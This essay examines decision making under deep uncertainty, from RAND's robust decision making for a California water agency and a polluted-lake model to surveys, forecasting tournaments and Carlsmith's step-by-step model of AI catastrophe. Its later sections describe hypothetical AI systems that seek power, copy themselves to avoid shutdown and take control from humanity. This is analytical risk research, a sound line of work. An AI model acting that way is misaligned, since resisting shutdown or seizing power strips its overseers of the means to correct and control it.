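Robust decision making applies the same reasoning with a computer model and many more futures. Lempert and his colleagues developed it at RAND, a US policy research organisation. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND used it with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. In 2005 the agency planned to meet growing demand by using 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water. It had not considered climate change, and in 2007 RAND helped it review the plan.

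The people involved first frame the decision by agreeing on their goals, the options, the uncertainties, and a model that connects them. Here the uncertainties included the future climate, the price of imported water, and whether the agency could meet its own recycling targets. The agency counted the plan as a failure in any future where its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original best estimate.

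Next, analysts test the plan against many possible futures. RAND ran the plan to 2030 under 200 combinations of assumptions, and it failed in nearly 120 of them.

The analysts then search the results for the conditions that best separate failures from successes, a step called scenario discovery. Three of the six uncertain quantities in the model mattered, and only in combination. The plan failed if rainfall fell by at least 10 percent, the share of rain reaching the aquifers fell by at least 3 percent, and climate change affected imports more than expected. The agency therefore gets a scenario to worry about from the model results, whereas in older scenario studies someone picks three or four futures by hand, and critics can call the choice biased.

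Finally, the participants revise the plan, test the new versions and compare their benefits and drawbacks. They can repeat the process until they find a plan they accept. The agency chose to expand its recycling and its storage of surplus water, and to review the plan regularly. The revised plan failed in 25 of the 200 futures. Adopting every improvement on the list would have removed almost all the failures but been harder to do. The analysts had no good cost data for the improvements, so they could only rank the plans by difficulty, and the agency had to judge how much difficulty to accept.

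### Plans with triggers

Most of the improvement came from the regular reviews. An adaptive plan specifies what to do now, what to monitor, and how to respond if the monitored quantity passes a set level, called the trigger. In RAND's version, the water agency would compare projected supply and demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap had grown too large. When RAND added only this rule to the 2005 plan, failures fell from nearly 120 to about 30.

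An adaptive plan depends on someone responding properly to its trigger. If the severe future arrives and the town with the extendable wall fails to extend it, the cost is 22 instead of 13. That wall's largest regret is then 12, the highest of the three, and the town would choose the high wall under minimax regret. In a real failure to respond, the Army Corps of Engineers learned in 1985 that its New Orleans elevations were out of date but kept using them. The adaptive plans that RAND tested included the corrective action, so the figure of 30 depends on the agency taking it, perhaps under managers who had no part in the original decision.

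The trigger must also leave enough time to act. If extending a wall takes ten years, the town has to begin while the water is still well below the top, so it may pay for an extension it turns out not to need.

### The polluted lake

*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) compares robust strategies with the strategy that maximizes expected utility and with the precautionary principle. Its test case is an imaginary town beside a clear lake. Development benefits the town but pollutes the lake, and if pollution passes an unknown threshold, the water suddenly turns cloudy, perhaps permanently.

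ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), an exercise for a university course, sets out the model. Phosphorus, the pollutant, follows the rule

next year's level = 0.2 × this year's level + 0.1 + the town's pollution,

where 0.1 is the average natural inflow. Above the threshold the lake also recycles 0.25 a year. The level starts at 0.125. Evidence from nearby lakes puts the threshold somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9, with a best estimate of about 0.8.

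Strategy A, which is optimal if the town fully trusts this estimate, starts with pollution of 0.31. After one year the phosphorus level is about 0.435, which is safe if the threshold is near 0.8. But if the threshold is 0.3, the lake turns cloudy almost at once, and stopping all pollution will not clear it, because natural inflow and recycling alone would hold the level at (0.1 + 0.25)/0.8, or about 0.44.

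The town gains 1 from each unit of pollution and loses 10 in a cloudy year, so one cloudy year cancels about 32 years of benefits at the starting level. The town can measure the threshold accurately only when the lake is close to it, so learning where the threshold is risks crossing it.

The course exercise compared A with a very cautious Strategy G, which starts at 0.01 and adds at most 0.01 a year. The figures are the average value to the town over 100 years, with later years discounted.

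| True threshold | Strategy A | Strategy G | Regret from the worse choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −310.8 | −17.4 | 293.4 (A) |
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.3 | 8.0 (G) |

If these were the only possible thresholds, the town should choose A only if it thought a threshold of 0.9 was at least 37 times as likely as 0.3. These numbers are rough because the instructor estimated G's settings from a graph and could not fully reproduce the 2007 results, partly due to misprints in the paper.

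Lempert and Collins tried three definitions of a robust strategy. One gives up some of the best possible result in return for less sensitivity to wrong assumptions. To apply it, they took a weighted average of a strategy's expected regret under the town's best estimate and under the worst alternative:

V = *z* × (regret under the best estimate) + (1 − *z*) × (regret under the worst case).

The weight *z* is the town's confidence in its estimate. At *z* = 1 the rule ranks strategies by expected utility, and at *z* = 0 it ranks them only by their worst case. Under the second definition, a robust strategy gives acceptable results in as many futures as possible, and Lempert and Collins suggested counting a regret of up to 12 as acceptable. In the course's version, G met that standard at every threshold tested, while A failed when the threshold was below 0.6. Under the third definition, a robust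 strategy keeps options open.

All three definitions led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins concluded that these strategies keep the spirit of the precautionary principle while addressing some of its shortcomings. In the table, a town that considered only the worst case would choose G however much development it gave up, whereas the weighted rule has the advantage of comparing that loss with the harm avoided. Lempert and Collins also concluded that robust strategies may be preferable to optimal ones if the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough alternatives, as with the extendable wall.

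The lake example is weaker evidence against expected utility than it first appears. Strategy A fails because the town's best estimate assigns a probability well under 1 percent to a threshold below 0.4. With only the two thresholds in the table, someone who assigned a probability of 3 percent to the 0.3 threshold would reject A by an ordinary expected-utility calculation. The problem was therefore an overconfident estimate. Robustness analysis is a good way to expose such an estimate, but challenging the experts during an elicitation might also have exposed it.

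Later researchers used the same lake to study disagreement about values. *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem with a deeply uncertain threshold response* (Singh, Reed and Keller, 2015) replaced the town's single measure of utility with several objectives. The researchers found that the expected-utility strategy did much worse on every objective when they widened the range of assumptions. *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support* (Lempert and Turner, 2020) adapted the model for groups that disagree about what the problem is.

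### What robustness costs

A robust option has to do tolerably well even in the worst future, so it usually gives up some performance in the others. The Institute of Medicine committee warned that such strategies tend to be conservative. If the probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are right, the extendable wall costs the town 0.5 million more than the low wall on average. That may be a fair price for protection against a wrong estimate, but the high wall would cost 4.1 million more.

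*Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) shows the same trade-off in a simulation of a more complicated problem. It compares decisions that treat estimated probabilities as exact with decisions that allow for errors in them. Allowing for a moderate amount of error gave the best worst-case performance, but treating the estimates as exact gave the best average performance when all the possible true probabilities had equal weight. Allowing for error therefore makes sense for someone who especially wants to avoid the worst results, but may not for someone who can withstand them.

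Sometimes no option is robust. If the town insisted on a regret of no more than 2 in every future, none of the walls would qualify. Lempert and three colleagues acknowledged in 2006 that for some problems no amount of effort will find a strategy that does reasonably well in most plausible futures. Singh and colleagues suggest then looking for new options, which is sound advice, or accepting a lower standard. Accepting a lower standard means deciding which futures the plan is allowed to fail in, and most people would want those to be the unlikely ones.

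### How likelihood comes back

Likelihood also affects which futures analysts include. Suppose someone proposes a fourth future, an enormous storm surge in which the low wall costs 60, the extendable wall 40 and the high wall 20. The extendable wall's largest regret rises to 20 while the high wall's stays at 7, so the high wall becomes the minimax regret choice. Whether to include the surge depends on how plausible it is, which is a judgment about probability even if nobody writes down a number.

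In an online discussion titled *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, one defender of the methods called the objection that the choice of futures is arbitrary "justified" and agreed that very unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive. The defender replied that researchers have methods for selecting relevant scenarios, though these also need judgment. The Institute of Medicine committee noted that some government departments, including the US Department of Defense, have moved away from worst-case scenarios toward more likely ones.

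The water agency's plan failed in 120 of 200 futures, but that is a 60 percent chance of failure only if all 200 are equally likely. If RAND had included more dry futures, the number of failures would have risen although nothing about the climate had changed, just as near-duplicate models distort an average. A planner who prefers the plan that fails in the fewest futures in effect gives each future the same weight.

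Minimax regret does not need weights, but its choice can depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose the town's engineers suggest a tidal barrier that would cost 15 in the mild and medium futures. In the severe future, a national grant would cut the town's share to 3. The barrier does poorly under the regret rule because its regret in the mild future is 13. But it lowers the best available cost in the severe future from 10 to 3, which raises the extendable wall's largest regret to 10, while the high wall's remains 7. The town would therefore switch from the extendable wall to the high wall, even though it would not build the barrier.

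*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) proposes giving a weight to futures that nobody has thought of. The rule favours a safe option over one that is open to bad surprises if that weight times the largest regret a surprise could cause exceeds the safe option's largest weighted regret in the listed futures. Suppose the town is choosing only between the extendable and high walls, and gives the three listed futures full weight. The high wall's largest regret is then 5. If a surprise could make the extendable wall cost 30 more than the high one, the rule favours the high wall when the weight on surprises is above 1/6. Somebody has to supply both the weight and the 30, and by definition there is no evidence about either.

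Climate researchers have argued about this for more than 20 years. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, published a set of greenhouse gas emissions scenarios. According to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), the scenarios' writers resisted pressure to say which was most likely. They argued that probabilities would mislead, partly because societies respond to what they expect. A forecast of high emissions, for example, might lead governments to adopt policies that prevent them. This is a good reason to distrust a single forecast, but an engineer designing a wall still has to decide how much to spend on protection against the highest scenario.

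A better answer, from robust decision making, is to bring in probability at the end, as in the study of Boston's water supply. Once analysts know the conditions under which a plan fails, they can work out how likely those conditions would have to be for another plan to be better. The town's threshold of 16 percent was found this way. The dispute is then only about whether the probability is above or below the threshold, and people with different estimates may already agree on that.

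### Evidence from use

RAND's analysis of terrorism insurance is an example of this approach. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US insurers dropped terrorism cover for commercial property, and in 2002 Congress passed a law committing the government to share the losses from very large attacks. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that after an attack Congress would pay nothing to owners without insurance.

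RAND ran a model with thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses Congress would cover. Lempert and colleagues report that if the two agencies had assumed almost any payment to the uninsured, they would have reached the opposite conclusion. Congress renewed the law, and RAND says its work contributed significantly to the debate, but Congress might have renewed the law anyway. The analysis shows convincingly that the official estimates depended on one doubtful assumption, though an ordinary sensitivity analysis of that assumption would have shown this too.

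Governments have used these methods fairly widely. The 2024 review of the IPCC's work lists water planning in the Colorado River Basin, where the US Bureau of Reclamation worked with seven states, and Costa Rica's evaluation of its national climate pledge. Flood planners in New Zealand and the Netherlands use a related method based on adaptive plans. The review, whose contributors include a RAND researcher, calls such uses successful. Widespread use is evidence that officials find the methods helpful, but not that their decisions turn out better.

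Better decisions are hard to demonstrate, because a region gets only one future and a good plan can still fail through bad luck. The drop from 120 failures to 25 in Southern California occurred in RAND's model, and RAND's account does not include what the region's water later cost. RAND says the process helped the agency win support for its plan from its constituents and ratepayers, including some who doubted climate change. That would be an achievement, since the usual approach tends to stall on this kind of disagreement, but the claim comes from the people who ran the process.

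Lempert (2025) now gives more attention to this political benefit in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, a RAND paper. He argues that some transformation of society is inevitable after 75 years of rapid growth in human activity, and that it will surprise experts along with everyone else. In such conditions, he says, advice based on predictions can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. He wants experts to use several models, keep learning, and work out robust solutions with the people affected. He thinks this could repair the "fractured conversations" between experts, decision makers and the public.

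Lempert (2025), in *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?*, goes further and says experts should help identify policies that will produce good outcomes "no matter what the future brings". This is a reasonable goal, but the methods cannot always achieve it, since Lempert and his colleagues had found that some problems have no robust solution. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, claims more modestly that people can manage uncertainty through their choice of action instead of relying on science to remove it. Building the extendable wall is one such action, provided that the town can afford it and someone keeps measuring the water level.

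## Surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI catastrophe

A break-even probability can end a dispute when everyone's estimate falls on the same side of it. Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe run from practically zero to 99 percent, so they fall on both sides of almost any threshold. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) attributes the lowest estimate to Yann LeCun and the highest to Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists. Thousands of other specialists have answered surveys or entered forecasting tournaments, and their answers depend heavily on the exact question and on who chose to reply.

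### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) is the best-known survey. In October 2023 the researchers emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 replied. The survey asked about half of them for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question set no time limit.

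The 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Kauk (2026) reanalysed them in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* and found that the middle 90 percent ran from 0 to 70 percent. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. An agency with a break-even probability of 10 percent would therefore act if it pooled the answers by taking the mean, but not if it took the median.

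In another part of the survey, 68 percent of respondents thought that machines able to outperform humans at every task would more likely be good for humanity than bad. Nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

### Wording and response rates

Grace and colleagues had three versions of the extinction question and assigned each respondent one of them at random.

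| Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| From future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| From human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| From future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be the more likely of the two. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. A smaller survey by the same researchers in 2022 also produced medians of 5 and 10 percent, so the difference is probably not an accident of sampling. No individual was inconsistent, because nobody saw more than one version of the question. The most likely explanation is that naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. This is the same kind of mistake as in Cooke's example of the jazz musician.

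The format of the answer also affects estimates. Nearly all the respondents were also asked to assume that machines would surpass humans at every task, and then to divide 100 percent among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9 percent, well below 16.2 percent, even though the category is broader than extinction and respondents were assuming that very powerful AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a million-fold between versions of a question, and were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples.

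Only 15 percent of the people emailed replied. Depending on the version of the question, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more. Among everyone invited, that share could be as low as 6 percent if all the people who didn't reply would have given a lower number, or above 90 percent if they would all have given 10 percent or more. Neither extreme is plausible. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague, paid respondents $50, and looked for a large bias but found no sign of one. Still, the median of 5 percent describes only the people who answered, and the field as a whole could differ somewhat.

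A less careful sample can give a very different answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event about AI risk, using a question adapted from the one that produced the 5 percent median. The audience's mean estimate before the event was 50.5 percent. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already, though the researchers also changed the question's wording slightly and offered ranges to choose from.

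### Superforecasters against specialists

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research organisation, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. It recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting events over months or a few years. The median AI specialist put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at roughly a tenth of that. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

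The institute ran a second study in April and May 2023 to find out what drove the disagreement about AI. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. Eleven people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were specialists whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The institute picked the two groups because they disagreed, so the gap between their views does not measure how divided the field is.

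Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Little of this small convergence came from the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice after the release of the AI model GPT-4.

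Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues then had the participants look for cruxes, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find that a system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap by about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

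There is a mathematical reason for the number to be small, although it seems to make it less likely that evidence will settle the dispute. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 25 percent and a sceptic at 1 percent, and both think a test has a 20 percent chance of finding a dangerous ability.

| | Now | If the test finds it | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 25% | 45% | 20% |
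| Sceptic | 1% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24 | 40.8 | 19.8 |

The average gap after the test is 0.2 × 40.8 + 0.8 × 19.8 = 24, the same as before. This would hold with other numbers too, because each person's present estimate is already the average of what they would believe after each result. So as long as two people have consistent beliefs and agree on how likely a finding is, they cannot expect it to narrow their gap. They can expect narrowing only if they disagree about how likely the finding is. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* makes a looser version of this point: if a question existed that would greatly reduce the disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

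The two groups chose different cruxes. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want. The sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and about demonstrations that AI systems seek power in harmful ways. In many cases, research that answered one group's questions would not have persuaded the other. This suggests that the groups have different models, as some of the experts on fine particles do.

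The sceptics and the concerned participants agreed that by 2100 AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave this a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 percent. They disagreed about whether AI systems would then commonly develop goals that endanger people, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

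Part of the gap also comes from timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450, so a question that stops at 2100 includes only the first date. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included less extreme outcomes, such as the loss of half the population or very low well-being, the median estimates were 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics.

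### Larger and smaller catastrophes

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first report, about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement among them and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. A chart of only their best guesses would therefore leave out about half of the variation.

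The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. If AI remains a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, the median expert puts the probability at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 1, 5 and 10 percent. Each figure is conditional on its scenario, so calculating an overall probability of catastrophe would also require the probability of each scenario. The institute summarises the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the probability by 2030 is more than 12 times as high in the second scenario.

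The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70 percent chance, the median expert 62 percent, and the median member of the public 35 percent. Superforecasters in 2022 had been far less worried than specialists about extinction, but here they were slightly more worried than the experts. Superforecasters' low extinction estimates therefore do not seem to come from a belief that AI is harmless.

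Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a threshold between these two. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. In late 2025 they ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers over several rounds. The 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk, looking five years ahead. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if governments and companies took no new precautions. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

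Nobody can combine the figures for those 18 risks as if the risks were independent, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapons risk. If the risks were independent, a 10 percent chance of each would make at least one catastrophe about 85 percent likely.

The table shows how much the event itself varies between studies.

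| Study and date of answers | Event | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction, or collapse lasting a million years | 2100 | Medians of 0.12% (sceptics) and 20% (concerned) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | Median 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Medians of 2% (slow progress) and 10% (rapid) |
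| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | 2030 | Mean of 21.5% for the highest-rated risk |

Ten percent of humanity is more than 800 million people, so the Delphi study's 21.5 percent is compatible with the panel's estimate of 1 percent or less by 2030. The first two rows also describe different events. A future in which AI permanently ruled over billions of living people would count as a catastrophe under the question put to the AI researchers, but not under the one put to the sceptics and concerned participants.

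### Disagreement about facts and about values

Experts can disagree about what AI will do or about what people should do in response, and studies often record both kinds of disagreement together. Field asked 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students to rate their agreement with nine statements, but did not ask them for any probabilities. Some statements were factual ("We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly") and others were about priorities ("Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks").

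Respondents fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that warnings are overstated. The other expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. These are mostly factual beliefs, but they correlated strongly with respondents' answers about when society should build AI that surpasses the best scientists. A survey cannot show whether the beliefs produce the preferences or the reverse.

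Respondents agreed more about priorities than about facts. In Field's sample, 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent thought such risks are generally overstated. At least 20 percent therefore agreed with both statements, which is reasonable if they thought the risk was small but serious. Some sceptics in the 2023 collaboration held this view. One saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity would die, since both were far too high.

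People who share a forecast can also want different things. Grace and colleagues found that 70 percent of researchers wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. But when asked what rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose a rate slower than the current one and 38 percent chose a faster one.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Only 21 percent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term means that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. People who knew it were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, or about 5 percent of the variation. The sample was also small. About 10 percent of the people Field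 contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers among them came from the fellowship programme where Field did the work.

Two other findings count against the explanation. Field had respondents read a short article, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and one ordinary news story, and then rate the statements again. Their views barely changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration also barely changed their views, even though they had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could summarise the other side's case.

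The Delphi study's scale of harm involves value judgments. It puts 1 million deaths and $100 billion of losses at the same level, which implies $100,000 per death, far less than US regulators use. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. Someone who thinks money matters much less than lives could accept all the experts' forecasts and still reject their ranking of the risks. The experts also judged who is responsible for dealing with each risk, and mostly named AI developers and governments. The study's definition of responsibility combines two factual questions, who is able to act and whose failure would let the harm happen, with a value judgment about who ought to act.

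### Moving forecasts of capability

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do can change quickly. In 2022, the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060, and a year later the date was 2047. Over the same period, the median answers to the two extinction questions stayed at 5 and 10 percent, and the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14 to 9 percent.

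This combination is possible because the two extinction questions asked in both years had no time limit, so someone could expect the same danger to arrive sooner without changing their answer. But members of the institute's 2026 panel argued that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. If AI researchers in 2023 had thought so too, their estimates should have risen.

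More recent evidence also shows technology changing faster than opinion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panel members predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a new model at just over 3 hours.

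Opinions about AI's overall importance changed much less. The institute asked panel members to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of those who answered both times stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. The scale measures importance rather than harm, so it does not show whether estimates of catastrophe have changed since 2023. No study has yet compared the same experts' answers to the same catastrophe question before and after the advances of 2026.

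### What 241 language models answer

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 large language models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's general extinction question. Each model answered five times at each of its settings. At the default settings, the models' median estimate was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The AI researchers' answers varied five times as much. The models gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88 percent of their answers.

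This agreement is weaker evidence than a consensus among 241 experts would be. Developers train their models on much of the same text, which may include the survey question and its published results. Kauk found that 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Developers also adjust their models after training, often in similar ways. If a model's answer mainly reproduces an average of what people have written, asking more models adds little information.

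The formula for averaging correlated estimates implies that if the errors of 241 models have a correlation of 0.5, their average is no more precise than that of two independent estimates. Even with a correlation of 0.1, it is less precise than the average of ten. The narrow spread of the answers cannot reveal the correlation, because an error that all the models share moves every answer in the same direction and leaves the spread unchanged.

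Two patterns are harder to explain as copying. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive. When models reasoned for longer, the upper end of the probability range they gave was also higher, although their estimate hardly changed. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did. Kauk allows that capable models might have some real knowledge of what AI systems can do, but thinks the closer agreement could equally come from shared training data. One possible test for copying would be to train a model without any published estimates and see whether it still estimates 10 percent.

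### What anyone can score

Repeated surveys and tournaments can show what specialists believe, how those beliefs relate to one another and whether they last. The evidence on these points is fairly good: the disagreement is large, it survived months of discussion, and much of it concerns how the world works rather than the value of a single number. But these studies cannot show whether anyone is well calibrated about AI catastrophe. Testing whether events that people call 5 percent likely happen 5 percent of the time requires many such events with known outcomes, and there has been no AI catastrophe on this scale. Saeri and colleagues therefore describe their figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

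Researchers can score the same people on questions that resolve sooner, much as Cooke weights experts by their answers to test questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament now have known outcomes, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on them, which gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction. Even if one group had done better, that would favour its estimate only if skill at forecasting subjects such as benchmarks carries over to forecasting extinction, which nobody has tested.

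Researchers can also work around the lack of outcomes by asking people to predict what a panel of experts will later believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about when AI will match skilled professionals resolves when most members of its panel agree that such AI exists. Researchers can eventually score the answers, but these are forecasts of opinion, and it is easy to misreport them as forecasts of events. According to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, the institute had to correct an error of this kind.

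The passage of time alone will not help much either. If the risk is spread evenly over the years from 2023 to 2100, the concerned group's 20 percent implies about a 2 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030, and the sceptics' 0.12 percent implies about 0.01 percent. If no catastrophe has happened by 2030, someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right should then favour the sceptics by only 50.5 to 49.5. Most of the collaboration's near-term questions will also resolve by then, and the results may show which group better understood the AI of 2030. The institute leaves open how much more that group's forecasts for 2100 should be trusted.

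## Step-by-step models of AI catastrophe

Anyone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 20 percent has combined several judgments, such as whether dangerous systems will exist and whether people could stop them. Some analysts estimate each of these separately and multiply. For three steps, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B).

The rule holds whether or not the steps are related, but only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Unlike a single number, an estimate in this form also lets two people who disagree find out which step they disagree about.

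### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at Open Philanthropy. It starts from the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI system that can plan may seek power unless its designers prevent it. Such a system would be harder to deal with than a leaking nuclear plant, because it would resist efforts to stop it. Carlsmith split the danger into six steps, all of which would have to happen by 2070.

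| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Probability | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | Progress may be slower |
| 2. They have strong reasons to do so | 80% | Collections of specialised tools may work as well |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to make than unsafe ones that still look worth using | 40% | Testing may expose most problems |
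| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Earlier, smaller failures may make people careful |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | People may still regain control |
| 6. This destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | A future run by AI might be a good one |

The total is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 percent. Carlsmith reported that this central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood, and that pessimistic and optimistic inputs gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 percent, without giving new figures for the steps.

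Open Philanthropy published twelve reviews, whose totals ranged from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent. It later paid for reviews by 21 superforecasters, who gave their final answers in May 2023. The table compares their median answers with those of Carlsmith and two earlier reviewers, Ben Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo.

| Step | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
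| 1. Possible | 65% | 30% | 77% | 80% |
| 2. Reasons to build | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safety much harder | 40% | 15% | 75% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 90% | 25% |
| 5. Loss of power | 40% | 30% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the steps | 5% | 0.4% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.4% | 65% | 1% |

The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three steps multiply to 42 percent, and Carlsmith's to 21 percent. For the last three steps, theirs multiply to 0.5 percent and his to 25 percent. So they thought dangerous systems were more likely than he did, but were far more confident that people would cope with them. Part of the gap comes from the sixth step, which is largely a question about values. A good record of forecasting elections or wars is little evidence that someone can judge how good a world run by AI would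 be.

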